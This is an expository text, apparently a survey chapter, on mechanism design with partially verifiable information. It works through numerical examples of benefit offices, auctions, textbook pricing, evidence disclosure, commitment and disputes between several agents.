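An honest mechanism fails when someone can gain by lying. A principal with money can offer that person at least as much for telling the truth.

Suppose the benefit office offers an adapted car, and its examiner still lets claimants overstate their condition by one grade. The car is worth $6,000 to a mild claimant, $5,000 to a moderate one and $4,000 to a severe one, because people with milder conditions go out more. As before, the office wants to serve only moderate and severe claimants. It now gives a car to anyone who writes "moderate" or "severe" and $6,000 to anyone who writes "mild". A mild claimant has no reason to exaggerate, since the car is worth no more to her than the cash. Moderate and severe claimants would rather have the cash, but they can't understate their condition, so they tell the truth as well.

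This requires both the money and the examiner. Everyone would write "mild" and collect $6,000 if there were no examiner, and without the money, mild claimants would write "moderate" and take the car.

But this is an expensive way to get people to fill in the form honestly. The office could get the same result without paying anyone by giving cars only to people who write "severe" and letting moderate claimants exaggerate. If the benefit were itself cash, the scheme would be pointless, because the office would end up paying everybody.

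The example also violates the nested range condition, yet a truthful mechanism works. Singh and Wittman, whose mechanisms need not be truthful, gave the designer more leeway by also allowing compensatory transfers. It is hard to say exactly when truthful mechanisms are enough once transfers are available. In *A response to "Mechanism Design with Partial Verification and Revelation Principle"*, Auletta, Penna and colleagues (2011) acknowledged a mistake in their own earlier answer to this question.

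### Cycles of lies

Suppose type θ's utility is v(x, θ) + t, where v(x, θ) is what outcome x is worth to her in money and t is the transfer she receives (negative if she pays). A direct mechanism gives anyone who reports θ′ the outcome f(θ′) and the transfer t(θ′). Honesty is optimal if

v(f(θ), θ) + t(θ) ≥ v(f(θ′), θ) + t(θ′) for every θ′ in M(θ).

In the diagram of dots and arrows used for the nested range condition, label each arrow with what type θ would gain from that lie before any transfers:

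gain(θ → θ′) = v(f(θ′), θ) − v(f(θ), θ).

The constraint then becomes

t(θ) ≥ t(θ′) + gain(θ → θ′).

Suppose some arrows form a cycle, so that θ₁ can pose as θ₂, θ₂ as θ₃, and so on back to θ₁. If we add up the constraints around the cycle, every transfer appears once on each side and cancels. So no transfers can satisfy the constraints unless the gains around the cycle add up to zero or less. For two types who can pose as each other, this means that swapping their outcomes must not raise their combined value.

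The condition is also sufficient. Let t(θ) be the largest total gain along any route of arrows starting from θ, counting zero for staying at θ. This maximum exists because going round a cycle never increases a route's total. If θ can pose as θ′, one route from θ goes to θ′ first and then follows the best route from there. So t(θ) is at least gain(θ → θ′) + t(θ′), as the constraint requires.

With free reporting, every arrow exists and f has to pass the test on every cycle. Each impossible lie removes an arrow and all the cycles that pass through it. If no cycles are left, there is nothing to test, and the principal can implement every social choice function at some cost. *Unidirectional Incentive Compatibility* (Krähmer and Strausz, 2024) gives the intuition for lies that go in only one direction. The principal can pay a type far more than she pays anyone that type can pose as. Normally those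 others would be tempted to pose as that type to get the larger payment, but here they can't.

Checking for cycles sorts the limits on reports differently from the nested range condition. A rule that lets people understate a walking distance by at most 50 metres violates the nested range condition but creates no cycles, because nobody can overstate. Letting people report anything satisfies the condition and creates every possible cycle.

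### Giving the good to the person who values it least

Suppose a principal has a good that is worth $1, $2 or $3 to an agent, depending on her type, and wants to give it only to the $1 type. This is impossible under free reporting. The $2 type would gain $2 by posing as the $1 type, and the $1 type would lose $1 by posing as the $2 type, so the gains around this cycle of misreports add up to $1.

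If agents can only understate their values, there are arrows from 3 to 2, from 3 to 1 and from 2 to 1, but no cycles. The formula for t(θ) gives transfers of $0, $2 and $3:

| True value | Honest report | Reports $1 | Reports $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | the good, worth $1 | – | impossible |
| $2 | $2 in cash | the good, worth $2 | – |
| $3 | $3 in cash | the good, worth $3 | $2 in cash |

Nobody gains by understating. The $1 type would love to report $3 and take the cash, but she can't.

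The principal could save some money by charging for the good. If the $1 type pays $1, she needs to pay the other two types only $1 and $2 to keep them honest. With one agent of each type, she still loses $2 overall. She can't charge more than $1 if the agent is free to walk away.

The principal now falls short of her goal only when participation is voluntary and subsidies are forbidden. If subsidies are allowed, the transfers above work even with voluntary participation. If subsidies are forbidden but participation is compulsory, she can charge $3 for the good and force the $1 type to buy it, since that agent has no other report to send. The other two types then weakly prefer to get nothing and pay nothing. When both restrictions apply, the $1 type pays at most $1, so the $2 type would gain at least $1 by posing as the $1 type, and the principal cannot pay the $2 type to report truthfully.

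A principal who only needs to break even on average may still manage it. If 70 of every 100 agents are of the $1 type, 20 of the $2 type and 10 of the $3 type, she collects $70 and pays out $40.

### A buyer and a seller

Voluntary participation and a balanced budget also make trade between two people difficult. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) restates the classic result of Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) that when both sides have private information and it is uncertain whether there are gains from trade, no feasible mechanism always produces the efficient outcome. Singh and Wittman show that partial verification may make efficient trade possible where it otherwise would not be.

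The example from Myerson's lecture shows how little verification this can take. The seller's value is $0 or $80 and the buyer's is $100 or $20, with all four combinations equally likely. The gains from efficient trade are $100, $20, $20 and $0, an average of $35.

An eager buyer will be honest only if she earns at least $40 on average. If she posed as a reluctant buyer, she would get the object half the time on terms that a reluctant buyer accepts, and it is worth $80 more to her than to a reluctant buyer. An eager seller needs at least $40 for the same reason. Each is eager half the time, so together they need $20 + $20 = $40 on average. Trade produces only $35, so an outsider would have to put in the missing $5.

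Now suppose an independent valuer can stop an eager seller from claiming that the object is worth $80 to him, while the buyer can still say anything. Only the buyer now needs to be paid for honesty, which takes $20 on average out of the $35. The following prices work:

- $20 if the buyer is reluctant and the seller is eager
- $80 if the seller is reluctant and the buyer is eager
- $40 if both are eager

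An eager buyer who tells the truth gains $60 or $20, for an average of $40. If she claims to be reluctant, she buys at $20 half the time and again averages $40. An eager seller who tells the truth averages $30. He would average $40 by claiming a value of $80, but the valuer prevents that. All the beneficial trades therefore happen without a subsidy, although one party can still lie freely.

### Why stopping buyers from overbidding doesn't raise revenue

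Moore showed in 1984 that a seller facing one buyer with finitely many possible values gains no revenue from a rule that stops the buyer from overstating what they can pay, even though the rule makes more allocations possible. Two papers from June 2026 extend this result to auctions with many bidders.

The example with values of $1, $2 and $3 shows why. An agent's *rent* is what they gain from taking part. If the $1 type gets the good at $1, the $2 type can pose as the $1 type and gain $1, and the $3 type can gain $2. The seller has to leave them these rents whether or not they get the good. With one agent of each type, giving the good only to the $1 type creates $1 of value and $3 of rents, so the seller loses $2. Selling to everyone at $1 leaves the same $3 of rents but creates $6 of value, so the seller earns $3. (The best price is $2, which earns $4.) Any allocation that skips a higher-value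 type in this way wastes value without reducing rents.

Krähmer and Strausz prove the general version for a continuum of types. In the usual theory, the allocation fixes the differences between types' rents. When types can lie in only one direction, the allocation sets just a minimum for these differences, and that minimum is the same as if the principal had filled in all the gaps.

Having several bidders complicates the problem, because giving more to one can take the object away from another. *On the sufficiency of unidirectional incentive compatibility in auctions* (Yoon, 2026) handles this with linear programming and finds that the highest possible revenue is the same whether or not bidders can overbid. *Optimal Auction Design for Constrained Buyers* (Berzack, Oshman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) rearranges which results follow from which of a buyer's bids. If her top tenth of bids used to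 bring her fewer units than her lower bids did, the new auction attaches those results to her bottom tenth instead. Each result is as likely as before, so the other bidders face the same odds and have no reason to change their bids.

Their theorem covers a wider family of constraints, including buyers who cannot risk any loss and buyers who cannot go into debt even temporarily. It requires that buyers with high values be no more constrained than buyers with low values, and that no buyer have a hard budget cap. Within that family, the constraints do not help a seller who cares about revenue, total value or a mixture of the two.

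Limits on misreporting can help a seller who wants the buyers to do well. Suppose a charity has one object to give to one of three people, whose values for it are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and wants to maximise what they gain after any payments. If people can bid anything, the charity's best option is to choose one of them at random, which yields 0.5 on average. If nobody can overbid, it can give the object free to the highest bidder, which yields 0.75. Berzack and colleagues study a case where people can bid anything but will not risk a loss. The highest bidder wins and usually pays nothing, but with a small probability she has to pay her whole bid. That risk deters anyone from bidding above her value, and the buyers still gain 0.7 on average.

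A principal also gains if she cares enough about who gets the good. Suppose she gains $6 when the $1 type has it and loses $5 when either of the other types does. If agents can report any type, she can't do better than keep the good. If they can understate their type but not overstate it, she can give the good to the $1 type. With three agents, one of each type, this costs her a net $2, so she comes out $4 ahead.

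Krähmer and Strausz find another exception in contracts with producers who can exaggerate their costs but not understate them, and whose earnings elsewhere depend on those costs. If producers could misreport in either direction, the best contract in their model would hold only one type of producer down to what she could earn elsewhere. When producers can only exaggerate, the principal can do this for every type with higher costs than that one, and the principal always does strictly better.

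### Student cards

Verification can raise a seller's revenue if it stops buyers from posing as people with lower values. *Price discrimination through communication* (Sher and Vohra, 2015) studies a seller with one item and a buyer who may have evidence about her value, such as a student card or an advertisement showing a competitor's price. As in Deneckere and Severinov's model, a buyer can pose as another type if she has all of that type's evidence. Sher and Vohra represent these possibilities as arrows in an *incentive graph*, like those above. They prove that the seller can ignore every arrow from a lower-value type to a higher-value one without changing the best possible revenue.

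Their main example is a textbook worth $3 to students who need it for a class, $1 to other students and $2 to everyone else. Suppose there are 100 buyers: 18 students who need the book, 12 students who don't, and 70 nonstudents.

| Who can prove what | Best offer | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can prove anything | $2 for everyone | 88 × $2 = $176 |
| Only students have a card | $2 for everyone, or a half-chance of the book for $0.50 with a card | 88 × $2 + 12 × $0.50 = $182 |
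| Everyone has a card showing whether she is a student | $3 for students, $2 for nonstudents | 18 × $3 + 70 × $2 = $194 |

If only students have cards, the seller can't charge them $3, because they would hide their cards and pay $2. An ordinary student discount would reduce revenue to $170. Charging $1 with a card would bring in the 12 students who don't need the book, but the other 18 would use the discount too.

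The seller can still offer cardholders something less attractive than the book. Sher and Vohra describe a lottery with a 50% chance of winning the book or, equivalently, a lower-quality version worth half as much. At $0.50, students who don't need the book are just willing to buy the lottery. Students who do need the book would gain $1.50 − $0.50 = $1 from the lottery, the same as from buying the book for $2, so they are still willing to buy the book. Nonstudents would prefer the lottery to the book, but they can't buy it without a card.

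A chance of one half earns the seller the most. Up to that point, the lottery brings in money from students who don't need the book without reducing other sales revenue. Beyond it, each extra percentage point would earn 12 cents more from those students, but the seller would have to charge the 18 who need the book 36 cents less in total to stop them from switching to the lottery.

More generally, the seller sets a buyer's rent at the largest amount required by any chain of types the buyer could pose as. A student who needs the book could pose as a nonstudent or as a student who doesn't need it. Either requires a rent of $1, so her price is $3 − $1 = $2. Without evidence, types line up by value and only one chain matters, but evidence can make the chains branch, and the seller may not know in advance which one will matter.

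Evidence can even leave a buyer with a higher value less likely to get the book. If we add a few students who value the book at slightly more than $2, they would gain almost nothing by buying it at $2 like the nonstudents, but about $0.50 from the lottery. They therefore choose the lottery, which gives them half a chance of getting a book that nonstudents with lower values get for certain.

Sher and Vohra's main result identifies when the seller never needs lotteries, whatever the buyers' values and their probabilities. The buyers whom someone else can imitate must fall into separate groups, so that each can pose as anyone in her own group and nobody in another. A buyer whom nobody else can imitate can pose as members of at most one group. This condition is very close to saying that the seller can see which group each buyer belongs to. The student card example fails it because students can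 pass as nonstudents but not the reverse.

A weaker condition is enough if the seller also knows which values go with which evidence. Whenever a buyer can pose as two types with different values, both lower than her own, the type with the higher value must be able to pose as the other. Evidence that meets this condition is called hierarchical, and fixed prices are then enough. The textbook example doesn't meet it, because a student who needs the book can pose as a nonstudent ($2) or as a student who doesn't need it ($1), but a nonstudent can't pose as a student.

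### Lotteries that look like haggling

Shops rarely sell a 50% chance of getting a textbook, but Sher and Vohra show that ordinary bargaining can produce the same result, even if the seller can commit only to honouring a final offer. The buyer makes a claim about herself. The seller then either asks for a better claim, or asks for evidence and names a final price. The buyer can leave at any point.

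When their equilibrium is applied to the 100 textbook buyers, nonstudents say what they are and pay $2. Students who don't need the book also tell the truth. Students who need it claim to be nonstudents two times in three and pay $2, and otherwise claim to be students who don't need it. When the seller hears that last claim, she tosses a coin. On heads, she asks for the card and offers the book at $1. On tails, she says the claim isn't good enough. Students who don't need the book then leave, and those who need it admit it and pay $3.

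The students who need the book gain $1 whichever claim they start with, since a coin toss between paying $1 and paying $3 costs $2 on average. The seller has no reason to cheat on the coin toss either, because both prices bring in the same revenue. Of the 18 buyers who claim to be students without a need for the book, 12 are truthful and 6 are not. A price of $1 sells to all 18 and brings in $18, while a price of $3 sells only to the 6 and also brings in $18. The "lottery" here is the risk that negotiations break down, and total revenue is $182, as in the best mechanism.

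In *Revenue Maximization With Partially Verifiable Information*, Reuter (2023) considers several bidders competing for a good. Their valuations are unverifiable, but each bidder has a partly verifiable characteristic that helps the seller predict that bidder's valuation. Reuter finds that the seller can obtain the highest possible revenue by adding a communication stage before the auction. Giving bidders the right to stay anonymous by skipping that stage does not change the best mechanism or benefit the bidders.

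## What can a principal achieve without money, and must she commit in advance?

Suppose the benefit office now hands out hours of home help. A claimant needs 10, 20 or 30 hours a week, with equal probability, and the office wants to give her exactly what she needs. Its loss is the square of the difference between the hours she gets and the hours she needs, so when it can't tell some claimants apart, its best choice is to give each of them their average need. Every claimant wants as many hours as she can get, and the office can't pay people to be honest. If it has no evidence beyond what claimants say, it can do no better than give everyone 20 hours.

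### Why silence gives people away

Now suppose every claimant has a medical assessment that proves how many hours she needs, and she can show it or withhold it. If everyone withheld it, the office would give each claimant 20 hours, so a claimant who needs 30 would do better to show hers. The remaining claimants would then need 10 or 20 hours, 15 on average, so a claimant who needs 20 would show hers too. The office would then know that anyone who shows nothing needs 10.

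Economists call this *unravelling*. Grossman and Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. Ben-Porath and colleagues give the general proof, which starts with the highest type and works down. In any equilibrium the highest type gets the response that fits it, since it could always prove what it is. No lower type can send the same message, because it would then get more than the principal gives it in equilibrium. The second-highest type therefore can't pass as the highest, so it does best by ruling out every type below it, and the same reasoning applies to each type in turn. The principal learns the agent's type without committing in advance. She only has to be sceptical and assume that whatever she sees comes from the lowest type that could have shown it.

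Unravelling depends on better proof earning a better response. Suppose the office can only grant or refuse a fixed package of help, and its gain from granting it is the claimant's need minus 15 hours. The average need is 20 hours, so there is an equilibrium in which nobody shows anything and the office grants every claim. A claimant who needs 30 hours could prove it, but she has no reason to because she gets the package anyway. In another equilibrium, the office refuses anyone who shows nothing, and only people who need 20 or 30 hours get help. The office prefers this second outcome and could guarantee it if it were able to commit to refusing claimants who show nothing.

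### When some people have no proof

Unravelling also stops if some people have nothing to show, as with Dye's evidence. Suppose half the claimants at each level of need never had an assessment. The office can no longer treat silence as a sign of low need, because some silent claimants need 30 hours.

Let v\* be the number of hours that the office gives to people who show nothing. A claimant with an assessment shows it if she needs more than v\* and hides it if she needs less. In equilibrium, v\* must therefore equal the average need of everyone who stays silent:

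v\* = E[need | no assessment, or need ≤ v\*].

Of the six equally likely kinds of claimant, the two who can prove a need of 20 or 30 hours do so. The three without an assessment stay silent, and so does the one who could prove she needs only 10 hours. The silent claimants' needs are 10, 20, 30 and 10 hours, so v\*, their average, is 17.5. Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that the equation for v\* always has exactly one solution.

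People without proof are worse off because others can hide evidence. A claimant who needs 30 hours and has no assessment gets 17.5, because the office can't tell her from someone who is hiding a low one. In Shin's (2003) model of share prices, which the survey also describes, a manager reveals successes as soon as she can prove them and never reveals failures. The firm's share price therefore falls while she says nothing, even if she has nothing to hide.

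### One check for two claims

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a yes-or-no decision in which the agent wants a yes whatever the facts are and the principal can check only one of the two facts that matter. For example, an employer may have time to interview only one of a job applicant's two former bosses.

Say the applicant earned a score from 1 to 5 in each job, and all 25 combinations are equally likely. The employer wants to hire him if the two scores add up to at least 7, as they do in ten of the combinations. She counts a bad hire and a wrong rejection as equally serious.

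Her best rule is to hire anyone who can show a 5. The applicant tells her which job to ask about, and she checks it. She wrongly hires applicants with scores of (5, 1) and (1, 5), and wrongly rejects those with (3, 4), (4, 3) and (4, 4), so she makes five mistakes across the 25 possible pairs of scores. If she also accepted a 4, she would make six mistakes, all of them bad hires.

To prove that no rule does better, Glazer and Rubinstein compare a deserving applicant, such as (3, 4), with two undeserving ones who each share one of his scores, such as (3, 1) and (1, 4). If the employer hires the deserving applicant after checking his first job, the applicant with (3, 1) could have said the same things and passed the same check. If she hires him after checking his second job, the applicant with (1, 4) could have done the same. So the two undeserving applicants' chances of being hired add up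 to at least the deserving applicant's chance, and her probabilities of a mistake for the three add up to at least 1. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the *L-principle* (the three applicants form an L on a grid of scores).

| Deserving | Undeserving, same first score | Undeserving, same second score |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (3, 1) | (1, 4) |
| (4, 3) | (4, 1) | (1, 3) |
| (4, 4) | (4, 2) | (2, 4) |
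| (5, 2) | (5, 1) | (1, 2) |
| (2, 5) | (2, 1) | (1, 5) |

No applicant appears twice in this table, so any rule makes at least one mistake per row, or five in all.

In some of their other examples, the employer does better by choosing at random which job to check, though she never needs more than a fair coin. Suppose a share δ of applicants deserve the job. If she rejects everyone, she is wrong with probability δ. If she asks for both scores, checks one at random and hires when it is correct, an undeserving applicant is hired at most half the time, so she is wrong with probability at most (1 − δ)/2. By choosing the better of these two rules, she can always keep her probability of error at or below 1/3.

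### Two letters out of five

In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006), the agent chooses what evidence to show but can show only some of it. One of the paper's examples can be adapted to the benefit office. Five doctors have examined a claimant, and each independently supports her claim with probability one half. The office wants to pay her if at least three doctors support her, but she has time to show only two letters. If the office accepts any two supporting letters, it wrongly pays every claimant who has exactly two, which happens with probability 10/32.

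The office does better if its decision depends on which two letters she shows. Suppose three of the doctors work at the hospital and two are family doctors, and the office pays only for two letters from the same group. Anyone with three letters has two from the same group, so the office still pays her. Only four of the ten ways to have exactly two letters put both in the same group, so the probability of error falls to 4 in 32.

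No rule that avoids lotteries makes fewer than four mistakes. To pay a claimant with a set of three letters, the office must accept some pair from that set, and then it also wrongly pays people who have only that pair. Each pair belongs to three of the ten possible sets of three. Three accepted pairs therefore cover at most nine sets, and the office makes a fourth mistake whether it refuses claimants with the tenth set or accepts another pair to cover it.

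Lotteries don't help either. Suppose the office responds to some letters by paying with a probability between 0 and 1, and consider the claimants whose best chance is the lowest such probability. If at least half of them deserve the grant, the office loses nothing by raising their chance to the next probability it uses. If fewer than half do, it loses nothing by refusing them all. Repeating this step removes every lottery.

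### Would she keep to the rule?

So far the principal has announced a rule and kept to it, but she may want to break it once she has heard the agent. Glazer and Rubinstein illustrate this with a television producer who wants a guest with strong political views. The candidate is a hawk (probability 0.2), a dove (0.2), a pretender who can talk like either (0.3), or someone who knows nothing and can only stay silent (0.3).

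The producer's best rule is to invite anyone who expresses a clear view. The candidate is a pretender with probability 0.3, and she then invites him by mistake. But if she expects pretenders always to talk like doves, a dovish candidate is more likely to be a pretender than a dove, so she would rather turn him away. She is still willing to follow her rule if pretenders talk like hawks half the time and like doves the other half. A dovish candidate is then a real dove with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.15) = 4/7, so she prefers to invite him. The pretender is invited either way, so he has no reason to behave differently.

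Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, in both of their models, when the number of types is finite, there is an equilibrium without commitment in which the principal does as well as under the best rule she could commit to. But this equilibrium may require people who are indifferent between answers to mix them in particular proportions, and they have no obvious reason to do so.

### A test in the laboratory

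*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) tested whether people reach this equilibrium. In the experiment, 192 students at the University of Nottingham played 30 rounds in a fixed role as sender or receiver, with a new random partner each round. The sender saw two cards worth 1 to 9 and told the receiver their values, truthfully or not. The hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11. In half the sessions the receiver chose one card to look at, and in the other half the sender chose which card to reveal. The receiver then accepted or rejected the hand. Senders earned a point (worth £0.50) for every acceptance, and receivers earned one for every correct decision.

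Receivers could not commit to a rule. In their best equilibrium, they accept exactly the hands that contain a card of 7 or more, which is the right decision for 66 of the 81 possible hands. This equilibrium exists whoever chooses the card, but both versions of the game also have equilibria that are worse for receivers.

| | Sender chooses the card | Receiver chooses the card | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
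| Good hands reported honestly | 85% | 92% | – |
| Bad hands reported honestly | 20% | 19% | – |
| Acceptance of hands with a 7 or higher | 82% | 76% | 100% |
| Acceptance of hands without one | 16% | 27% | 0% |
| Correct decisions by receivers | 77% | 78% | 81% |

Senders were good at this. With a bad hand that contained a high card, they usually told the truth about that card and exaggerated the other one. When senders chose which card to reveal, they revealed the higher one 96% of the time. Receivers were less consistent. When they chose which card to check, they picked the one with the higher claim only 65% of the time, and none did so in every round. They also accepted too many hands after seeing a low card that matched the sender's claim.

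The right to choose the card did not significantly affect how often receivers were correct. This agrees with the theory, but receivers fell a few points short of the best equilibrium in both versions. They could have done better than that equilibrium against the senders they actually met. A receiver would have been right 85% of the time by checking the higher claim and accepting only if it was true, it was at least 7, and the sender had called the hand good. This rule benefits from the fact that some senders admitted to a bad hand even though they gained nothing by it.

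Since no receiver could commit, the experiment doesn't measure how much commitment would have added. It suggests that the receivers' main problem was inconsistency, so a written rule might have helped them simply by guiding their decisions.

### What commitment can and cannot buy

Commitment has no value if some equilibrium without it gives the principal as much as her best committed rule. The home-help example shows why this can happen. The office would like to give 10 hours instead of 17.5 to the claimant who is hiding an assessment for 10. With commitment, it could promise to reward her for showing the assessment, but it would have to give her at least the 17.5 hours she already gets by hiding it.

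The office could instead commit to giving silent claimants only 10 hours. Nobody would then gain by hiding an assessment, but people without one would also get 10 hours, including those who need 30. Over the six kinds of claimant, the squared errors would total 500, compared with 275 when silent claimants get 17.5 hours.

The principal's goal matters greatly here, as an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues shows. The agent's type is a whole number from 1 to 1,000. Type 1,000 has probability 2/1001 and can prove nothing. Every other type has probability 1/1001 and can either prove its number or stay silent. The principal names a number, and the agent wants that number to be as high as possible.

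Suppose first that the principal gets 1 if she names the exact type and 0 otherwise. Without commitment, she responds to silence by naming 1,000, because that is the most likely silent type whatever the other types do. Everyone then stays silent, and she is right with probability 2/1001. With commitment, she can promise to name 0 if the agent is silent and the true number if the agent proves it. Every type from 1 to 999 then proves its number, so she is right with probability 999/1001. She is off by 1,000 when the type is 1,000, but her payoff is 0 for any wrong answer, regardless of the size of the error.

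Now suppose she loses the square of her error. Naming 0 for type 1,000 is suddenly very expensive. She does better to answer silence with 1, which changes nobody's behavior, and better still to answer with 2, even though type 1 then stops proving her number. She can go on improving the rule in this way until types 1 to 61 are silent along with type 1,000. The average of that group, counting type 1,000 twice, is

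(1 + 2 + … + 61 + 2 × 1,000)/63 ≈ 61.8.

Type 62 prefers to prove her number and type 61 prefers to stay silent, so the silent group is stable. Since 61.8 is also the principal's best response to silence from exactly this group, she would choose it without a promise, and she gains nothing by committing in advance.

Sher showed in 2011 that commitment has no value for a principal whose payoff is concave in her action, as with squared error. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017), in *Evidence Games*, extended this to principals who choose a reward without using lotteries and whose expected payoff, whatever they believe about the agent's type, rises up to some best reward and falls after it. A principal who cares only about matching the agent's type exactly doesn't meet this condition, because if she thinks the agent is either type 5 or type 900, her expected payoff has two separate peaks.

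In a 2025 working paper, Ben-Porath and colleagues give a condition that covers all of these results. Suppose a rule is optimal for a principal who can commit. If she gets the same payoff from every best response the agent has to that rule, then some equilibrium without commitment also gives her that payoff.

With two outcomes and no indifferent types, as in Glazer and Rubinstein's models, this condition always holds because every best response gives each type the highest possible chance of the outcome that type prefers. It also holds if the optimal rule involves no lotteries and each type always wants either a higher or a lower action. It fails for the principal who wants exact hits. Her best rule makes silence as attractive as possible without making types who have proof prefer it. Some of these types are then indifferent between showing proof and staying silent, and she does worse if they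 stay silent.

The condition concerns the optimal rule, so a researcher must already know something about that rule to use the condition. Ben-Porath and colleagues admit that this makes the condition hard to interpret. It is more useful for explaining why the known results hold than for predicting new ones.

Commitment can matter even in a small problem where every claimant ranks the outcomes the same way. Glazer and Rubinstein give an example with three actions, adapted here to the benefit office. Every claimant prefers a car to cash and cash to nothing. The office wants to give cars to the 40% of claimants who can't use buses and cash to the 60% who can. Only claimants who can use buses have a bus pass, and they can hide it. The office scores 1 for a correct award, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal.

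If the office can commit, it can give cash to anyone who shows a bus pass and refuse everyone else, which scores 0.6 on average. But then anyone who shows no pass must need a car, and an office that hadn't committed would give her one. People with passes would then hide them to get cars. Without commitment, the office scores only 0.2 in any equilibrium, for example by giving everyone cash.

### When the agent can change what there is to prove

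These results take the agent's type as given. If the agent can influence it, the principal's response to evidence also affects what the agent does beforehand. In another example from the survey, a manager who cares only about today's share price chooses between a project worth 4 for certain and one equally likely to be worth 6 or 0. She can sometimes prove the result before the market sees it. If investors expect the safe project, they value a firm that discloses nothing at 4. The manager then prefers the gamble, because she can reveal a 6 and hide a 0. So choosing the safe project can't be an equilibrium, even though it is worth more on average.

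Preusser (2022), in *Costly Evidence and the Value of Commitment*, finds that commitment is valuable in a related setting. For example, a regional government can invest in a project before asking an agency to fund it. The agency can't see how the government invests, but it sees proof of the project's quality. If the agency funds every project that is worth its cost, the government aims for projects that only just qualify, and the agency gains nothing from them. In Preusser's model, an agency that can't commit typically does no better than if it had decided without evidence.

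With commitment, the agency sets the bar above the project's cost, so it turns down some projects that are worth funding. It may also have to fund some bad projects, since otherwise the government might not risk investing at all. Preusser assumes a simple form for the cost of investing, so the exact rule is less certain than the general point that an agency must be able to refuse things it would be happy to accept if it wants to influence what people bring to it.

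### One good and several candidates

The argument from the home-help example extends to several agents who compete for one good. In *Mechanisms with Evidence*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019) consider a dean who can give a new post to one of several departments, with no payments. Each department wants the post and privately knows how much its candidate would be worth to the dean. They assume that these values are independent, that each department has evidence only about its own candidate, and that the evidence is normal.

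They find that the dean needs neither lotteries nor commitment. She can imagine a separate two-person game with each department, in which she uses what it has shown to estimate its candidate's value with as little squared error as possible, and the department tries to make her estimate high. She then gives the post to the department with the highest estimate. A department's best strategy doesn't depend on what the others know or do, so it makes no difference whether they report together or one after another.

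With Dye's kind of evidence, this leads to a *favoured-agent* rule. Suppose two departments, history and physics, each have a candidate who is equally likely to be worth 10, 20 or 30 to the dean. Physics can prove its candidate's value three times in four, and history one time in four. The equation for v\* gives 15 for physics and 19 for history. Silence from physics is worse news because physics usually has proof, so it is more likely to be hiding a low value.

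History is therefore the favoured department, and 19 is the threshold. If physics doesn't prove a value above 19, history gets the post without having to show anything. If physics does prove a value of 20 or 30, the post goes to whichever department has proved the higher value. Two departments with equally good candidates can thus face different rules only because one of them finds it harder to document its case. (A similar rule is best when the dean must pay to check claims herself, but then she does need commitment.)

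The 2019 results also cover tasks that some people want and others want to avoid, and public projects such as a hospital whose cost residents share. The results require that all types of an agent care about the same thing, though some types may want more of it and others less.

### Choosing between projects

An agent's preferences may also depend on what he knows. In *Project selection with partially verifiable information*, Goel and Hann-Caruthers study a principal who must choose exactly one project from a list. The agent knows how profitable each project is and has his own favourites. He can understate a project's profitability but not overstate it.

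If the agent could claim anything without evidence, the principal could only fix a list of acceptable projects and let him pick his favourite. If his preferences were unrelated to profit, she would then earn no more than by choosing a project at random. With evidence, the list can depend on the profits he proves. Goel and Hann-Caruthers show that in every truthful mechanism, the proven profits determine which projects are available, proving higher profits never removes a project, and the agent gets his favourite of those available.

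With two projects, the best such rule always keeps one available as a default and adds the other if its profit reaches a cutoff. The principal would like to lower the cutoff when the default is poor, but she can't, because the agent could then get the second project by hiding evidence that the default is good.

If profits are independent of the agent's tastes, the principal earns the most on average by setting the cutoff at the expected profit. The agent's choice then gives her no information about the default's profit, so when he picks the other project, she gives up the expected profit of the default. If she instead wants the best chance of getting the more profitable project, she sets the cutoff at the median profit. Suppose each profit is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the agent is equally likely to prefer either project. With a cutoff of 0.5, she earns 0.5625 on average, compared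 with 0.5 from a random choice and 0.667 if she could see the profits herself.

The cutoff falls as the agent's interests move closer to the principal's, which gives the agent more freedom, at least when both payoffs are normally distributed. Goel and Hann-Caruthers expect cutoffs to remain optimal with more than two projects but have not proved it.

They assume that the principal can commit. She must commit if the agent reports everything, because she would want to overrule him if she learned, for example, that the default would earn 0.9 and his favourite only 0.6. In the evenly spread example, however, she can get the same result without commitment if he tells her less. He asks for the project he wants and, if it isn't the default, proves only that its profit is at least 0.5. She then expects it to earn 0.75 on average and the default to earn 0.5, so she agrees. If he asks for the default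 or proves nothing, she expects the other project to earn about 0.42, so she chooses the default.

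## What changes when several agents hold evidence?

With one agent, the principal sees only what that agent chooses to show. A second agent who knows the same facts can contradict the first and may be able to prove that she is lying.

The office in the earlier example wants to give drivers cash and non-drivers an adapted car, although each group prefers the other option. It had no safe response to a claimant who showed only a birth certificate. Now suppose a neighbour knows whether she drives. The office relies on her licence or travel pass if she shows one, and otherwise on the neighbour's word. If the neighbour is honest, a driver who hides her licence still gets cash, so she gains nothing. If she shows it, the neighbour's word has no effect, so he has no reason to lie.

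Bull and Watson prove that this works generally when all the agents know the same facts and their evidence is normal. If one agent shows something irrelevant, the principal can ignore that agent and rely on the others, so the principal no longer needs a safe response.

### Letting the other side speak first

When evidence isn't normal, the order in which people speak can matter. Bull and Watson's example can be told as a dispute between a tenant and her landlord. The landlord owes the tenant $100 unless he has both a gas certificate and an electrical certificate. He has at least one, and they both know which he has. He has time to show only one at the hearing, and she has no documents. The court can only order the payment or refuse it.

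Suppose first that both sides speak at the same time. By the weak revelation result, we need only consider mechanisms in which both sides honestly state which certificates the landlord has, and the landlord also shows one. Suppose he shows the gas certificate when he has both. Now suppose the tenant says "gas only", while the landlord says "both" and shows the gas certificate.

- If he has only the gas certificate, he is lying. The court must order the payment, or he would always tell this lie.
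- If he has both, she is lying. The court must refuse the payment, or she would always tell this lie.

The court sees the same thing in both cases, so it can't get both right. The same problem arises if he shows the electrical certificate when he has both certificates.

The court succeeds if the tenant speaks first. She says which certificates he has, and he then shows one. The court refuses the payment if she said "both" or if he shows a certificate that she said he lacked. Otherwise it orders the payment. If he has both and she says "gas only", he shows the electrical certificate and the court refuses the payment. If he has only the gas certificate, he can't contradict her, so the court orders the payment.

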